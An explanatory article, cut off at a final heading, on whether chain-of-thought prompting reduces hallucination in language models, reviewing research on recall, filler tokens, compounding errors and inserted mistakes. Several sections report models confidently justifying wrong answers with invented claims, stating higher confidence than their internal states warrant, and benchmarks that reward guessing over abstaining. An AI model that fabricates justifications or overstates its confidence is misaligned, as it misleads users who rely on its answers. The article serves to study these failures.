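# Chain-of-thought prompting and hallucination: what written reasoning steps can and cannot verify

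## Hallucination, chain-of-thought prompting and the case for using one against the other

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2022 to raise scores on mathematics problems and logic puzzles. People now often recommend it to reduce hallucination, the tendency of these models to state falsehoods as fact. Whether it helps depends on what the written steps do, which depends on how a model produces text.

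### How a model produces an answer

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks one, the program appends it to the text, and the computation runs again on the lengthened text. Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*, write the process as a product:

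$$P_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an answer of $m$ tokens, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$, and $\theta$ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Each factor in the product is the probability of a token given the text before it. None of them measures whether the text is true, so a false sentence can receive a higher probability than a true one if it fits the preceding text better. A developer can attach a search engine, whose results then become part of $x$. Without one, the model has only the prompt, its own output so far and its parametric knowledge, which is what training has stored in the weights.

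In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace falsehoods to pretraining rather than to this word-by-word procedure. They point out that human speakers also produce one word at a time. Pretraining, the first stage of training, fits a model to the distribution of a huge body of text. A model that fits this distribution well produces text that looks like what people write, and for many questions a wrong answer looks exactly like a right one. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, to give Kalai's birthday in day-month format only if it knew. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

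### Three causes of a false answer

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Definitions differ mainly on whether an unsupported statement counts if it is true. Kalai and colleagues use the term for plausible falsehoods, while *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) includes any plausible language with too little grounding in the input, the retrieved evidence or relevant knowledge. Under the broader definition, a summary that adds a detail missing from the source document contains a hallucination even if the detail is true.

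The same wrong answer can come about in quite different ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

The fact may be missing from the model altogether. Birthdays are the clean case, because nothing about a person predicts the date and a model that never met it in training has no pattern to fall back on. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on errors of this sort by way of a simpler task: given a statement, classify it as valid or invalid. Their test set is half valid statements and half random errors, and the model's own probabilities serve as the classifier, with anything above a fixed threshold counting as valid. Then

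$$G \geq 2M - \frac{V}{E} - \delta$$

where $G$ is the rate at which the model generates errors and $M$ is the rate at which it misclassifies statements. The fraction divides the number of valid statements, $V$, by the number of possible errors, $E$, and it is small for birthdays because each person has 364 wrong dates. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration, which ordinary pretraining keeps low. When the classifier can do no better than a coin flip, $M$ is near one half and the bound on generated errors comes close to 1. A related result is easier to picture. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, one should expect the model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

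These bounds apply to base models, which have only been pretrained. Later training could teach a model to abstain, meaning to decline to answer or say it does not know. Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage this because they give "I don't know" zero points, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but not lower it.

A second possibility is that the weights contain the fact but the model fails to retrieve it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, give the example of Oasis, whose first gig was at a club called the Boardwalk. A model may fail to name the band when given the venue, but still name the venue when asked about Oasis. To separate missing facts from unretrieved ones, they took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and first gave each model the original passage up to the point where the key name appears. They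 counted a fact as encoded if the model supplied the name in most of its attempts. They then asked about the same fact without the passage, in two phrasings and in both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini-3, leading models at the time, encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them when answering directly. The standard for recall is strict, since a model has to answer all four questions correctly. Wikipedia is also text that developers are especially likely to train on, so the share of missing facts must be larger for obscure or private information.

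In the remaining case, the model has all the information it needs but draws the wrong conclusion. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK and told it to give only the number. In ten trials it returned 2 or 3. The word is in the prompt, but part of the difficulty is that the model receives it in chunks such as D/EEP/SEE/K and has to work out the letters. Everyday questions can produce the same kind of failure. One test in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* uses questions in which a familiar association suggests one answer but a physical or procedural constraint in the prompt points to another.

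### Chain-of-thought prompting

The method comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). At the time, people usually set a model a task by putting a few solved examples in the prompt. In one of the paper's examples, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the question is how many he has now. The standard version gives only the answer, 11. The model then gets a new problem, in which a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more, and it wrongly answers 27. The chain-of-thought version of the example includes the working, which is that Roger started with 5, two cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. Given this example instead, the same model, with its weights unchanged, imitates the working too. It writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answers 9.

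Later that year, Kojima, Gu and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) that the examples were not essential. They put the sentence "Let's think step by step" at the start of the model's answer, let the model write its reasoning, and then fed that reasoning back with a second phrase asking for the final answer. The accuracy of a version of GPT-3 rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set.

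Both teams tested mainly arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems, the last being toy tasks such as joining the last letters of several names or tracking whether a coin is still heads up after a series of flips. Chain-of-thought prompting helped mostly on problems that need several steps. Wei and colleagues saw tiny or negative changes on one-step arithmetic, and Kojima and colleagues found no improvement on their two commonsense sets. Some of the commonsense questions required facts. Wei and colleagues' example chain for whether a pear would sink in water states the density of a pear and then compares it with that of water, so the conclusion depends on the recalled density. But neither team set out to measure hallucination. Wei and colleagues listed better factual accuracy as future work and warned that there is "no guarantee of correct reasoning paths".

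Most current models no longer need chain-of-thought prompting. Developers train reasoning models, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning counterpart of DeepSeek-V3, spells out DEEPSEEK letter by letter and reliably counts one D. Research papers often use one name for both methods. Calderon and colleagues, for example, use "thinking" both for prompted steps in older models such as GPT-4.1 and for the built-in kind in GPT-5. The two still need separate treatment because a result about one may not hold for the other, since training changes the model itself and a prompt changes only what it writes on one occasion.

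Advice from companies that make language models reflects this change. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, included a technique called "chain-of-thought verification", which meant asking Claude to explain its reasoning step by step before giving a final answer. Anthropic has kept the name in the current version, but now tells developers to turn on the model's built-in thinking and read a summary of it when an answer looks wrong.

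### The case for it as a remedy

Support for chain of thought as a treatment for hallucination is easy to find. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, report that it lowers the rate of medical hallucinations, though a non-trivial rate remains. Anh-Hoang and colleagues report significant reductions in cases where the wording of the prompt matters. The survey *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and describes a shift from "black-box responses" to "auditable reasoning chains". None of these works sets out the underlying argument premise by premise, but it seems to need four:

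1. Many false answers come from answering too directly.
2. Writing steps makes the model work the answer out.
3. The model, or a person reading the steps, will notice a mistake in them.
4. Whoever notices the mistake will repair it.

Anthropic's *Let Claude think* gives an intuitive version of the first premise, comparing a model to someone just out of bed who has to answer complicated questions at once. Kojima and colleagues borrow psychologists' distinction between fast, intuitive "system 1" tasks and slow, multi-step "system 2" tasks, and place the failures of ordinary prompting in the second group. The premise also has experimental support. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then justified it with further false claims. They attribute this to the models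 over-committing to an early mistake. If so, putting the reasoning first should help.

The formula supports the second premise, because each step a model writes joins $y_{<t}$ and becomes input for everything after it. By the time the model has to add 6 apples, the intermediate result 3 is already in the text. Wei and colleagues tried to rule out two simpler explanations. They had the model write a row of dots before answering, to test whether the extra computation alone was responsible. They also moved the reasoning to after the answer, to test whether the prompt was only activating relevant knowledge. Neither variant did better than standard prompting on GSM8K. The steps helped when they were written in words and came before the answer.

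The third premise relies on the steps being readable. Wei and colleagues say that a chain offers a chance to find where the reasoning went wrong, and Anthropic says it "can reveal faulty logic or assumptions". Both are referring to a human reader. For models checking their own work, Zhang and colleagues report encouraging figures. They found that ChatGPT could identify 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 could identify 87%. The fourth premise appears in the advice to feed a model's output back to it and ask it to verify or expand on what it wrote, which Anthropic says "can catch and correct inconsistencies".

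Premises 1 and 2 are about producing an answer, and premises 3 and 4 are about checking one. The two pairs support different conclusions, though people often conflate them. If the first pair holds, answers with steps are right more often on average than answers without them, but that doesn't show which answers are wrong. Treating a particular answer as checked because it came with steps requires the second pair as well. The GSM8K scores bear only on the first pair, because the researchers checked those answers with an answer key rather than with the written steps.

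### Verification and explanation

Verification is a procedure whose outcome depends on whether the answer is correct. The cafeteria problem can be checked by working backwards from the answer, subtracting the 6 apples the cafeteria bought and adding back the 20 it used. An answer of 9 gives 23, which matches the starting number in the question, while an answer of 27 gives 41, which does not. Verification can be imperfect, but a wrong answer must be more likely to fail than a right one.

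A clear and useful explanation of how one might arrive at an answer can accompany a wrong answer as easily as a right one. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought from LaMDA, a Google model, that had ended in wrong answers to GSM8K problems. In 46% of them, the reasoning was almost correct, with a calculation slip or a single missing step.

Developers' guides contain both procedures, sometimes on the same page. Google Cloud's *Instruct the model to explain its reasoning* asks a model what a sentence about a chef and a pale-looking chicken most likely means, first plainly, then with a request for reasons, then step by step. The three answers differ slightly, and the last two include reasons. The exercise has no check that could have rejected any of them, and Google Cloud says only that the technique "can sometimes improve accuracy and nuance". Anthropic suggests having Claude search the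 source documents for a direct quotation to support each claim in a finished draft, and delete any claim that has none. This is verification, at least of whether the documents support the draft, because a claim without a supporting quotation fails the check. The technique that the same guide calls "chain-of-thought verification" meets the definition only if the person reading the summary can tell a sound step from a faulty one.

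## How writing out steps helps a model recall facts

The first two premises were that models give many false answers because they respond too directly, and that writing out steps makes them work the answer out. Both are easiest to defend for questions that require combining several facts.

### Questions that join facts

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) gives the example "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" To answer immediately, a model has to identify the performer as John Lennon and then recall his wife, Yoko Ono, before it produces its first token. The computation for a token passes through the network's layers once, in a fixed order. If the layers that supply Lennon's wife come before the layers that identify Lennon, the model can't use his name to recall her. A model that first writes "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon"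 avoids this problem because the next pass can start with his name already in the text.

Balesni and colleagues tested this with invented facts, which no model could have memorised. They trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on statements about fictional characters, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in the city of Showing. The models learned the individual facts, and when they wrote out steps they could also say where Russ's spouse was born. Without steps, their accuracy was no better than chance. The order of the layers can't fully explain this, because Llama 3 8B still failed without steps when the researchers trained its earlier layers on the marriages and its later layers on the birthplaces. Models did combine two facts without steps when both had appeared in the same training document or the same prompt, or when one was a real fact from pretraining.

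Newer models are better at combining facts without writing out steps. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of these two-fact questions correctly and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell to 34% with three facts, and every model scored at or near chance with four. Written steps therefore still matter for longer chains of facts.

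### Encoding and recall

Reasoning also helps models answer questions about a single fact, even though there is nothing to work out. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) forced three reasoning models to leave their chain of thought empty. Accuracy on two sets of factual questions fell by an average of 6.9 percentage points. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, dropped from 60.1% to 45.2% on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions.

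The distinction that Calderon and colleagues draw between encoding a fact and recalling it suggests how this is possible. Their definitions start from a grade, $g(q)$, which is the share of a model's gradable answers to question $q$ that are correct, out of eight attempts. For a fact $f$,

$$\text{encoded: } \exists q \in \mathcal{E}_f,\; g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{known: } \forall q \in Q_f,\; g(q) > 0.5$$

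where $\mathcal{E}_f$ contains two prompts with the original Wikipedia passage and $Q_f$ the four questions without it. The researchers chose the asymmetry between "at least one" ($\exists$) and "all" ($\forall$) on purpose, since one success is enough to show that the fact is stored, but it does widen the gap between the shares of encoded and known facts.

Other results point to the same gap without relying on those thresholds. Almost all of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions, such as naming the band that first played at the Boardwalk, than on direct ones. When Calderon and colleagues offered four possible answers, the disadvantage disappeared, so the models could recognise names they had failed to produce. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) describes a similar gap after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). Accuracy on open-ended TriviaQA questions fell from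 63.1% to 43.8%, while accuracy on multiple-choice versions hardly changed.

Across more than 4 million answers, Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning let models recall 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. For GPT-5 and Gemini-3, reasoning cut the share of facts they could not recall from between a quarter and a third to 11–12%. The gains were largest where direct recall was weakest. Gemini-3-Pro's recall of encoded facts rose by 20.1 points for the least-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and by 11.3 points for the most-visited fifth.

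Calderon and colleagues considered two other explanations. One is that reasoning makes answers more varied, so a model gets the right one by luck more often. That would make a model more likely to be right at least once in eight attempts, but it would not make it right more consistently, as the reasoning models were. The other explanation is that the models infer the fact from other things they know. Reasoning recovered under 20% of the facts that were not encoded, which counts against this explanation, but less than it seems to, because a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer it. Still, these are simple facts that need no inference, so recall is the more natural explanation.

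The results differed for models that reasoned only because a prompt told them to. Chain-of-thought prompting made Google's Gemma 3 models more likely to be right at least once but less likely to be right consistently, as one would expect if it mainly made their answers more varied. GPT-4.1 improved modestly on both measures. These models also differ from the reasoning models in size and other training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training a model to reason. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that "think step by step" will bring the same gains. When Ma and Hewitt added that phrase to the prompts of models that already reasoned, recall improved by only 0.8 points on average.

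Training made a larger difference. Ma and Hewitt trained GPT-OSS-20B with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to trivia questions, and its TriviaQA score rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. In many of the questions it newly got right, the correct answer appeared earlier in the chain, but the reasoning did not become noticeably better to a human reader. On SimpleQA, a much harder set, accuracy rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, perhaps because a model of that size never stored many of the facts.

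The first premise therefore holds for the many errors where the model's weights contain the fact but a direct answer misses it. Writing out steps helps little with facts the weights do not contain, such as an obscure person's birthday.

### The computational buffer

It is not obvious why writing out steps would help a model recall a fact when there is nothing to work out. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Thinking to Recall* using Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B, which all let a user switch reasoning on or off. The weights are the same in both modes, so any difference in results must come from the reasoning rather than from stored knowledge. The researchers used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected selection from SimpleQA, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which is built from templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?"

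They sampled up to 100 answers to each question and calculated pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets, and the advantage often grew with $k$. This suggests that reasoning makes likely answers more likely and also brings out answers that the model would almost never give otherwise. However, pass@k counts a question as solved even if only one of 100 answers is correct, and a user would have no way to tell which one.

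Reasoning did not help more on questions that SimpleQA-Verified labels as multi-step or as requiring reasoning than on simple ones, although the set contains few such questions. Gekhman and colleagues then tested whether the content of the steps mattered. They replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's chain of thought with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to match the original length, and had the model answer from there. On SimpleQA-Verified, the model's single-attempt accuracy was 20.6% without reasoning and 26.2% with this filler. On EntityQuestions, the filler raised it from 45.7% to 55.4%.

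The model might perform better just because reasoning mode is on, whatever the chain contains. To test this, the researchers left reasoning on but wrote "Let me think." only once. The model did worse than when the phrase was repeated, so the extra length helped. In one case, the question was when the Inventors Hall of Fame inducted Mary Engle Pennington. Without reasoning, the model answered 2019. With reasoning, it gave the correct year, 2018, though its chain did little more than restate the question and plan a web search it could not run. The repeated phrase also led to 2018, while the single sentence led to a wrong answer.

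Gekhman and colleagues call this a computational buffer. Every token, even a meaningless one, gives the network another position for computation, and later positions can use the results. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) observed such computation directly in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They asked questions like "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" and put filler, such as a row of dots, before the answer. DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54% to about 72%.

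Brauer and colleagues then used the logit lens, which converts the network's internal state at a given position into the tokens it most resembles. In questions that required adding two facts, the first number appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, both numbers were usually still there, so it had retrieved the facts but failed to add them. To check that the answer depended on these states, they copied the states at the dots from one question into another. With 100 dots, the model then gave the answer to the first question 13% of the time.

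Filler does not always help. It brought no benefit when Brauer and colleagues placed it before the question, and a third model, Qwen 3 480B, gained nothing from it on addition. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, more filler improved performance on SimpleQA-Verified up to about 2,048 tokens, but performance declined at 4,096 and beyond. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports a much sharper drop in a smaller model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, 512 added spaces raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 65.0% to 67.5%, but 2,048 cut it to 32.5%. Older models often gained nothing from filler. Wei and colleagues, for example, found that a row of dots did no better than standard prompting.

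The buffer is a problem for the second premise, since a model can benefit from producing text that contains no visible reasoning. On a single attempt, the buffer may even account for most of the gain. In a later part of their study, which used slightly smaller sets of questions, Gekhman and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning was 27.9% accurate on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions, not far above the filler. But over many attempts, no amount of filler matched real reasoning.

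### Factual priming

For simple questions, the chains rarely derive the answer. They tend to list possible answers, mention related facts or describe a search. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the related facts helped the model recall the answer, much as thinking of one thing makes it easier for people to recall associated things. They call this effect factual priming.

To test this, the researchers had a language model extract the facts from each chain and delete any that restated the question or gave the answer away. They then turned off Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning and gave it the remaining facts as context. These short lists recovered most of the improvement in pass@k. A control text of the same length, which repeated "There is no factual information in the context.", did considerably worse. When the researchers left reasoning on and replaced the chain with the list, the model did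 as well on EntityQuestions as with its full reasoning, while using far less text.

One of the questions was "What is the name of the 10th King of Nepal?" Without reasoning, the model wrongly answered Jitari Malla. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The researchers then switched reasoning off and gave the model the list of the first nine kings, without the statement that Birendra was the tenth. It again answered Birendra. When given the meaningless text instead of the list, it named the seventh king.

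After listing nine kings, the model still has to recall the tenth from its weights, because his name can't be deduced from the other nine. The list arguably does make the question easier by changing it to who came next, so it is hard here to separate cueing a memory from working towards an answer.

In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to add facts to a small, incomplete set of retrieved ones, and had a second model answer questions using the expanded set. With Qwen2.5-7B in both roles, accuracy on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, rose from 32.7% to 40.9%. The second model's weights stayed fixed, so the improvement had to come from what the first one wrote. More than half of the added facts were ones that direct prompting had failed to bring out.

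Research on where recall fails suggests why a cue can have so much effect. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them complete it. For answers longer than one token, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. Some of that gain comes from the hint itself, since anyone told that the host of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" might guess Paris. So the researchers also tried wrong beginnings of the same type and similar probability, such as "L" for London. Models continued the correct beginning more confidently than the wrong one in roughly 60–67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

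Many recall failures happen at the start of the answer. Facts written beforehand can change which token the model starts with, because that choice depends on all the text so far. In line with this, with 16 sampled chains of thought, Llama 3.1 8B reached the right answer at least once for 77% of the errors that the right first token had corrected. But the model could not reliably find the right beginning by comparing its confidence in different ones, because it usually remained more confident in its original, wrong beginning.

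### False facts in the chain

Writing out facts can help a model recall an answer, but those facts come from the same weights as the answer and can also be false. Ying and colleagues, for instance, rewarded added facts during training for leading to the right answer and did not separately reward them for being true.

Gekhman and colleagues measured how often false facts in a chain accompany a wrong answer. They took 100 chains for each question, extracted the facts and had Gemini-2.5-Flash check each one with web search. They excluded chains that stated no facts or whose facts the checker could not confirm or refute. They called the remaining chains clean if all their facts were correct and hallucinated if at least one was false.

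| Question set | Right answers after clean chains | Right answers after hallucinated chains |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

The labels are imperfect. The researchers checked 20 of them by hand and found all 20 accurate, but they had told the checker to mark a fact as incorrect if it found no evidence either way, so some true but obscure facts may have been labeled false.

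A more serious problem is that a model could both state false facts and answer wrongly because a question is hard, without one causing the other. If a model knows little about a minor novelist, it will probably get both the novelist's life and the title of the book wrong. To control for this, Gekhman and colleagues compared chains for the same question. They kept questions with at least ten clean and ten hallucinated chains, and left out those where the model was always right or always wrong. For each question, they plotted the share of right answers after hallucinated chains against the share after clean ones. If false facts made no difference, the points should scatter around a line with slope 1. The fitted slopes were 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions.

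This points to a real but much smaller effect than the table suggests, and even these slopes may exaggerate it. A share based on as few as ten chains is noisy, and noise in the clean-chain figures pulls a fitted slope below 1 even if there is no effect. The comparison also can't show that the false fact caused the wrong answer, because both could result from the same unlucky start to a chain.

Correct facts in the steps don't guarantee a correct answer, which matters to anyone hoping to use the steps as a check. On SimpleQA-Verified, 58.6% of the chains in which every fact the checker examined was correct still ended in a wrong answer. About a quarter of the hallucinated chains ended in a right one.

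Selecting chains by their facts still helped somewhat. Gekhman and colleagues calculated that keeping only chains that stated facts would raise accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9% to 30.2%, and that also requiring all of those facts to be correct would raise it to 31.3%. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 56.9%, 58.4% and 59.8%. More than half of the improvement on each set came from selecting chains that stated facts, and the rest required a checker with access to web search.

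## How a chain of plausible steps reaches a wrong conclusion

Suppose someone asks a model whether a certain person was born in Australia's capital. The model writes that the person was born in Sydney, that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and that the person was therefore born in the capital. Each sentence reads well and the conclusion follows from the first two statements, but the capital is Canberra, so the answer is wrong.

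An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The argument about Sydney is valid but not sound. A reader who checks only whether each step follows from the earlier ones will find no error. The reader needs a fact from outside the argument to spot the false premise, which reads just like the true one.

### Kinds of error

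A false premise can also be a misstated rule. *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (Amjith, Dusad and colleagues, 2025) includes a chain that begins by stating that each interior angle of a regular polygon with $n$ sides measures $180n/(n-2)$ degrees. The fraction is upside down, so the formula gives 360 degrees for a square instead of 90. Every later step can apply the formula correctly and the chain can still reach a wrong answer.

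A model can also misread the problem and answer a different question. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the task is to find $p(8)$ for a polynomial of degree 5, but the chain addresses $p(6)$ for a polynomial of degree 3.

In an invalid inference, the premises are true but the conclusion does not follow. An example is checking that $n^2+n+41$ is prime for $n = 1$, 2 and 3 and concluding that it is always prime. When $n = 40$, it equals 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A miscalculation is a simpler error, such as writing 42 + 14 = 54 in a solution whose plan is correct.

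Some chains make one of these mistakes and still reach the right answer. Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives 1/4, which happens to be correct. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted such cases from a small model into six types. The most common was an operation the model had not shown to be allowed, such as dividing by $x$ without checking that $x$ is not zero. Another type was the "miracle step", in which a confused derivation suddenly produces the correct expression.

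Mang and colleagues suspected that the model already had access to the answer in these cases. They made it answer without reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The correct one was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for the other types. Memorisation during pretraining is a likely explanation, though the experiment doesn't establish it.

Larger models also reach right answers through faulty reasoning. Mang and colleagues picked 32 questions on which the small model's correct answers had all come from faulty reasoning. On these questions, 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25 came from faulty reasoning. The rates are presumably lower on ordinary questions, since the researchers chose these to provoke the problem.

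### The arithmetic of compounding

Long chains offer more places to go wrong. If each of $n$ steps is correct with probability $p$, and the steps are independent, the probability that all of them are correct is $p^n$. Ten steps at 95% reliability are all correct about 60% of the time:

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

Now suppose the model catches and fixes half of its errors as it goes. The chance that a step leaves an uncorrected error falls from 5% to 2.5%, and the chance of a correct chain rises to about 78%:

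$$(1 - 0.05 \times 0.5)^{10} = 0.975^{10} \approx 0.78$$

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) describes a well-known argument, made by the AI researcher Yann LeCun and others, that language models are doomed on long outputs because small errors compound. If each token independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, 100 tokens are all right only 37% of the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same calculation to show how much small improvements matter. If each step is correct with probability $p$, the chance of a flawless chain falls to one half after $\ln 0.5 / \ln p$ steps, which is about 14 steps at 95% reliability and 69 at 99%.

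Real steps are not independent, and the formula can be wrong in either direction.

Treating errors as independent is too pessimistic when they cluster. If half of a model's problems are easy, with 99% reliability per step, and half are hard, with 91%, the average is still 95%. But the model completes about 65% of its ten-step chains without an error, compared with about 60% if errors were independent, because more of the errors fall in the same chains. *Beyond Exponential Decay* similarly argues that most tokens are nearly certain given the text before them, so the risk is concentrated in a few key tokens, and that later tokens can correct earlier errors. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) also rejects independence, arguing that errors are correlated because the network processes every token with the same fixed matrices. A chain with a mistake in it can also still reach the right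 answer, as the cancelled 6s show.

The formula overestimates accuracy when one error makes the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best of these, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

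To test whether earlier errors lead to later ones, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The larger that share, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3. The researchers call this self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to continue text will continue error-filled text with more errors. Smaller models also did worse at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were correct, so some of the decline was due to length alone.

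Self-conditioning begins only after a mistake, so it lowers the chance that a chain recovers but not the chance that it is flawless. It therefore casts more doubt on the 78% figure than on the 60% one.

Qwen3 models in thinking mode did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues think reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. But these models also worked without their reasoning from previous turns, and they did not refer back to their previous answers. Working without earlier output is harder within a single chain, because later steps usually need earlier results.

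### Snowballing

The best-known account of one error leading to others comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose 2023 study introduced the term "hallucination snowballing". They wrote 500 questions of each of three types:

- whether a certain number is prime
- whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college
- whether a list of 12 flights contains a route between two cities

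"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" tested GPT-4 and ChatGPT on yes-or-no questions that were expected to be too hard to answer in a single token. Yet GPT-4's first token was "Yes" or "No" 95.67% of the time, and ChatGPT's 98.40%. GPT-4 got 83.40% of the questions wrong and ChatGPT 60.13%. Both models always went on to justify their wrong answers. For instance, GPT-4 said that 9,677 is not prime and gave the factorisation 13 × 745, which equals 9,685.

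Zhang and colleagues then took the false claim out of each justification and asked the same model about it in a new session. This time, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9,677. Overall, GPT-4 recognised 87% of its false claims and ChatGPT 67%, but the rates varied widely between tasks. ChatGPT recognised 96.6% of its invented flights as false, but only 36.9% of its invented factorisations. The design also favours a model that tends to answer "no". All the numbers in the first set were prime, so "no" was the right answer to every question about a proposed factor. GPT-4's 92.5% on that set may therefore overstate how well it could tell true factors from false ones.

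Adding "Let's think step by step" cut the share of wrong answers to 3.87% for GPT-4 and 9.40% for ChatGPT, and neither model got any senator questions wrong. This strongly supports the idea that many false answers come from answering too directly, at least for questions designed to be hard to answer that way.

Writing the steps first kept the models from committing to an early yes or no, but errors could still snowball from a false step. In 55 of GPT-4's 58 remaining wrong answers, and 123 of ChatGPT's 141, the model made a false claim that it could reject when shown the claim alone. In one flight problem, ChatGPT wrote that a city had three outgoing flights when it had two, then based its route on the flight that didn't exist.

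Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found a similar split between models' internal states and their stated confidence. They trained a simple classifier on the internal states to predict whether a chain was correct. Given one correct and one incorrect chain, the classifier would rank the correct one higher about 95% of the time. Yet when the models rated their own confidence out of 5, they gave wrong chains an average of 4.55 and correct ones 4.87.

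### Inserting errors into a chain

To measure how well models recover from a mistake, researchers can write one into a partial solution and let the model finish it. *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 13 models this way, using 100 GSM8K problems for each type of change. In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, a friend gives him three times as many, and he then gives away half. The altered solution had 42 + 14 = 54 instead of 56, and GPT-4o mini halved 54 and answered 27. In another, the altered solution had 40 − 7 = 89, and Gemini 3 Flash called this a typo and used 33.

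Wrong arithmetic lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points on average, but nearly all of the damage was in small models:

| Model | Accuracy after a correct start | Accuracy after an arithmetic error |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |

Other changes did less harm. Switching units partway through lowered scores by about 9 points, though some questions never specified a unit for the answer. Adding a false equation and attributing it to the problem's author lowered them by 3, and leaving out steps lowered them by 2. Random arithmetic errors such as 40 − 7 = 89 are also easier to notice than most real ones.

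Subtler errors on harder problems can do much more damage. Amjith and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write a plausible but flawed first step for 100 competition problems. Continuing from those steps, the small model Qwen3-4B solved about 20% of the problems. A version trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics solved 19%, compared with 41% on problems without the flawed step.

### Recovery in reasoning models

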